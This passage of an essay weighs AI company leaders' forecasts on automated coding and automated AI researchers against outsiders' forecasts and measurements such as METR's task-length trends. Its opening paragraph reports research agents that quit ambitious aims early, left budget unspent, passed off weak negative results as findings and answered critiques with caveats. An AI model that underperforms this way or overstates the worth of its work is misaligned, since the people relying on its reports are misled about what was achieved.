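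The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas were close to the authors' own. The agents then tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and presented these as findings. In both runs, the agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half its budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats when it should have redesigned the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

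These results support OpenAI's claim about the intern, since an agent that can build and run experiments but can't tell when to abandon one is roughly what OpenAI described in September. They also count against any suggestion that an automated researcher already existed in mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about March 2028. There were only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and both companies have released stronger models since. No person was given the same six days for comparison, and the original authors had spent months on their questions.

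OpenAI might point to its system's accepted conference papers when its target for an automated researcher falls due. Kirgis and colleagues explain why this would prove little. NeurIPS has twice sent a set of papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. A company can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submitted twenty would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

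In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the companies' own figures to challenge forecasts of imminent automation. He estimated how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. The limit was about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for researchers' unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tests of AI on software tasks gave limits 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

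Part of that difference arises because METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled programmer who is new to the code. An expert who knew the code might be up to ten times as fast, but dividing OpenAI's 33-fold gap by ten still leaves a factor of more than three.

Naam's figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI allows a rough check of the March 2028 target. If an automated researcher has to succeed at 80% of the tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, that figure must double a little over seven times. At one doubling every four months, the recent rate in METR's tests, agents would reach 40 hours around March 2029, a year late. Meeting the target would require a doubling about every ten weeks. Naam found that OpenAI's real figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts he was criticising.

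This check may be too harsh. As agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which can hold down the success rate even when the improvement is large. An automated researcher might also be useful despite failing often if it noticed its mistakes and tried again. But a system that ran whole projects would need to handle tasks much longer than a week, which makes the target harder to reach than this calculation implies.

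### Outsiders who were too slow

People with no stake in AI companies have also made large errors, mostly by underestimating progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

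Andrej Karpathy, a programmer who helped to found OpenAI but no longer worked there, changed his mind about AI agents within two months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 Karpathy called the agents "slop" and thought they would need another decade. By December he was describing them as a powerful alien tool that was transforming his profession. Meanwhile, Wiblin had been preparing a video on why experts' dates were getting later. He now thinks it may be the worst-timed thing he has published.

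Outsiders also disagreed about how much AI was speeding up AI companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in 2026 before METR's investigation, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. That looks too cautious now. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had come closer in July. He estimated how much Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code would raise a researcher's total output if the code was as good as before. In every economic model he tried, coding agents more than doubled that output. Other METR staff disagreed with him, and output per researcher isn't the same as the pace of progress.

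The sceptic Naam argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. But he added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

Not every outsider has erred in this direction. *Introducing AI 2027* reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026, written before he joined OpenAI. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, but the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. The review found the forecast impressively accurate overall, though the reviewer was by then working with Kokotajlo.

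### How much can five claims show?

Altman and OpenAI met two of the five claims by some reasonable measure, and Amodei and Zuckerberg missed the other three. To someone with no prior idea how often such claims come true, two successes in five would suggest only that the true rate is probably between 15% and 73% (a 90% range). Even that range is too precise, because Amodei made both of his forecasts in a single answer, OpenAI judged its own target, and people remember a famous failure better than a modest forecast that came true.

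All three misses were about coding, and in each the executive named a date that was too early. Commercial bias would produce such errors, but so would honest enthusiasm. Comparing the executives with outsiders doesn't settle which it was, because outsiders' own dates moved by years during 2026 and most of their past errors were dates that were too late. There is reasonable evidence that some executives have been too optimistic about automated coding, but no evidence yet about the dates for automated research.

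Even the size of the likely error is unclear. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months, and at Anthropic it took 14 to 18 months. If OpenAI's 29-month timeline for an automated researcher slipped by the same proportion, the system would arrive between mid-2031 and early 2033. If OpenAI's record with the research intern is the better guide, OpenAI will at least announce in March 2028 that the system has arrived.
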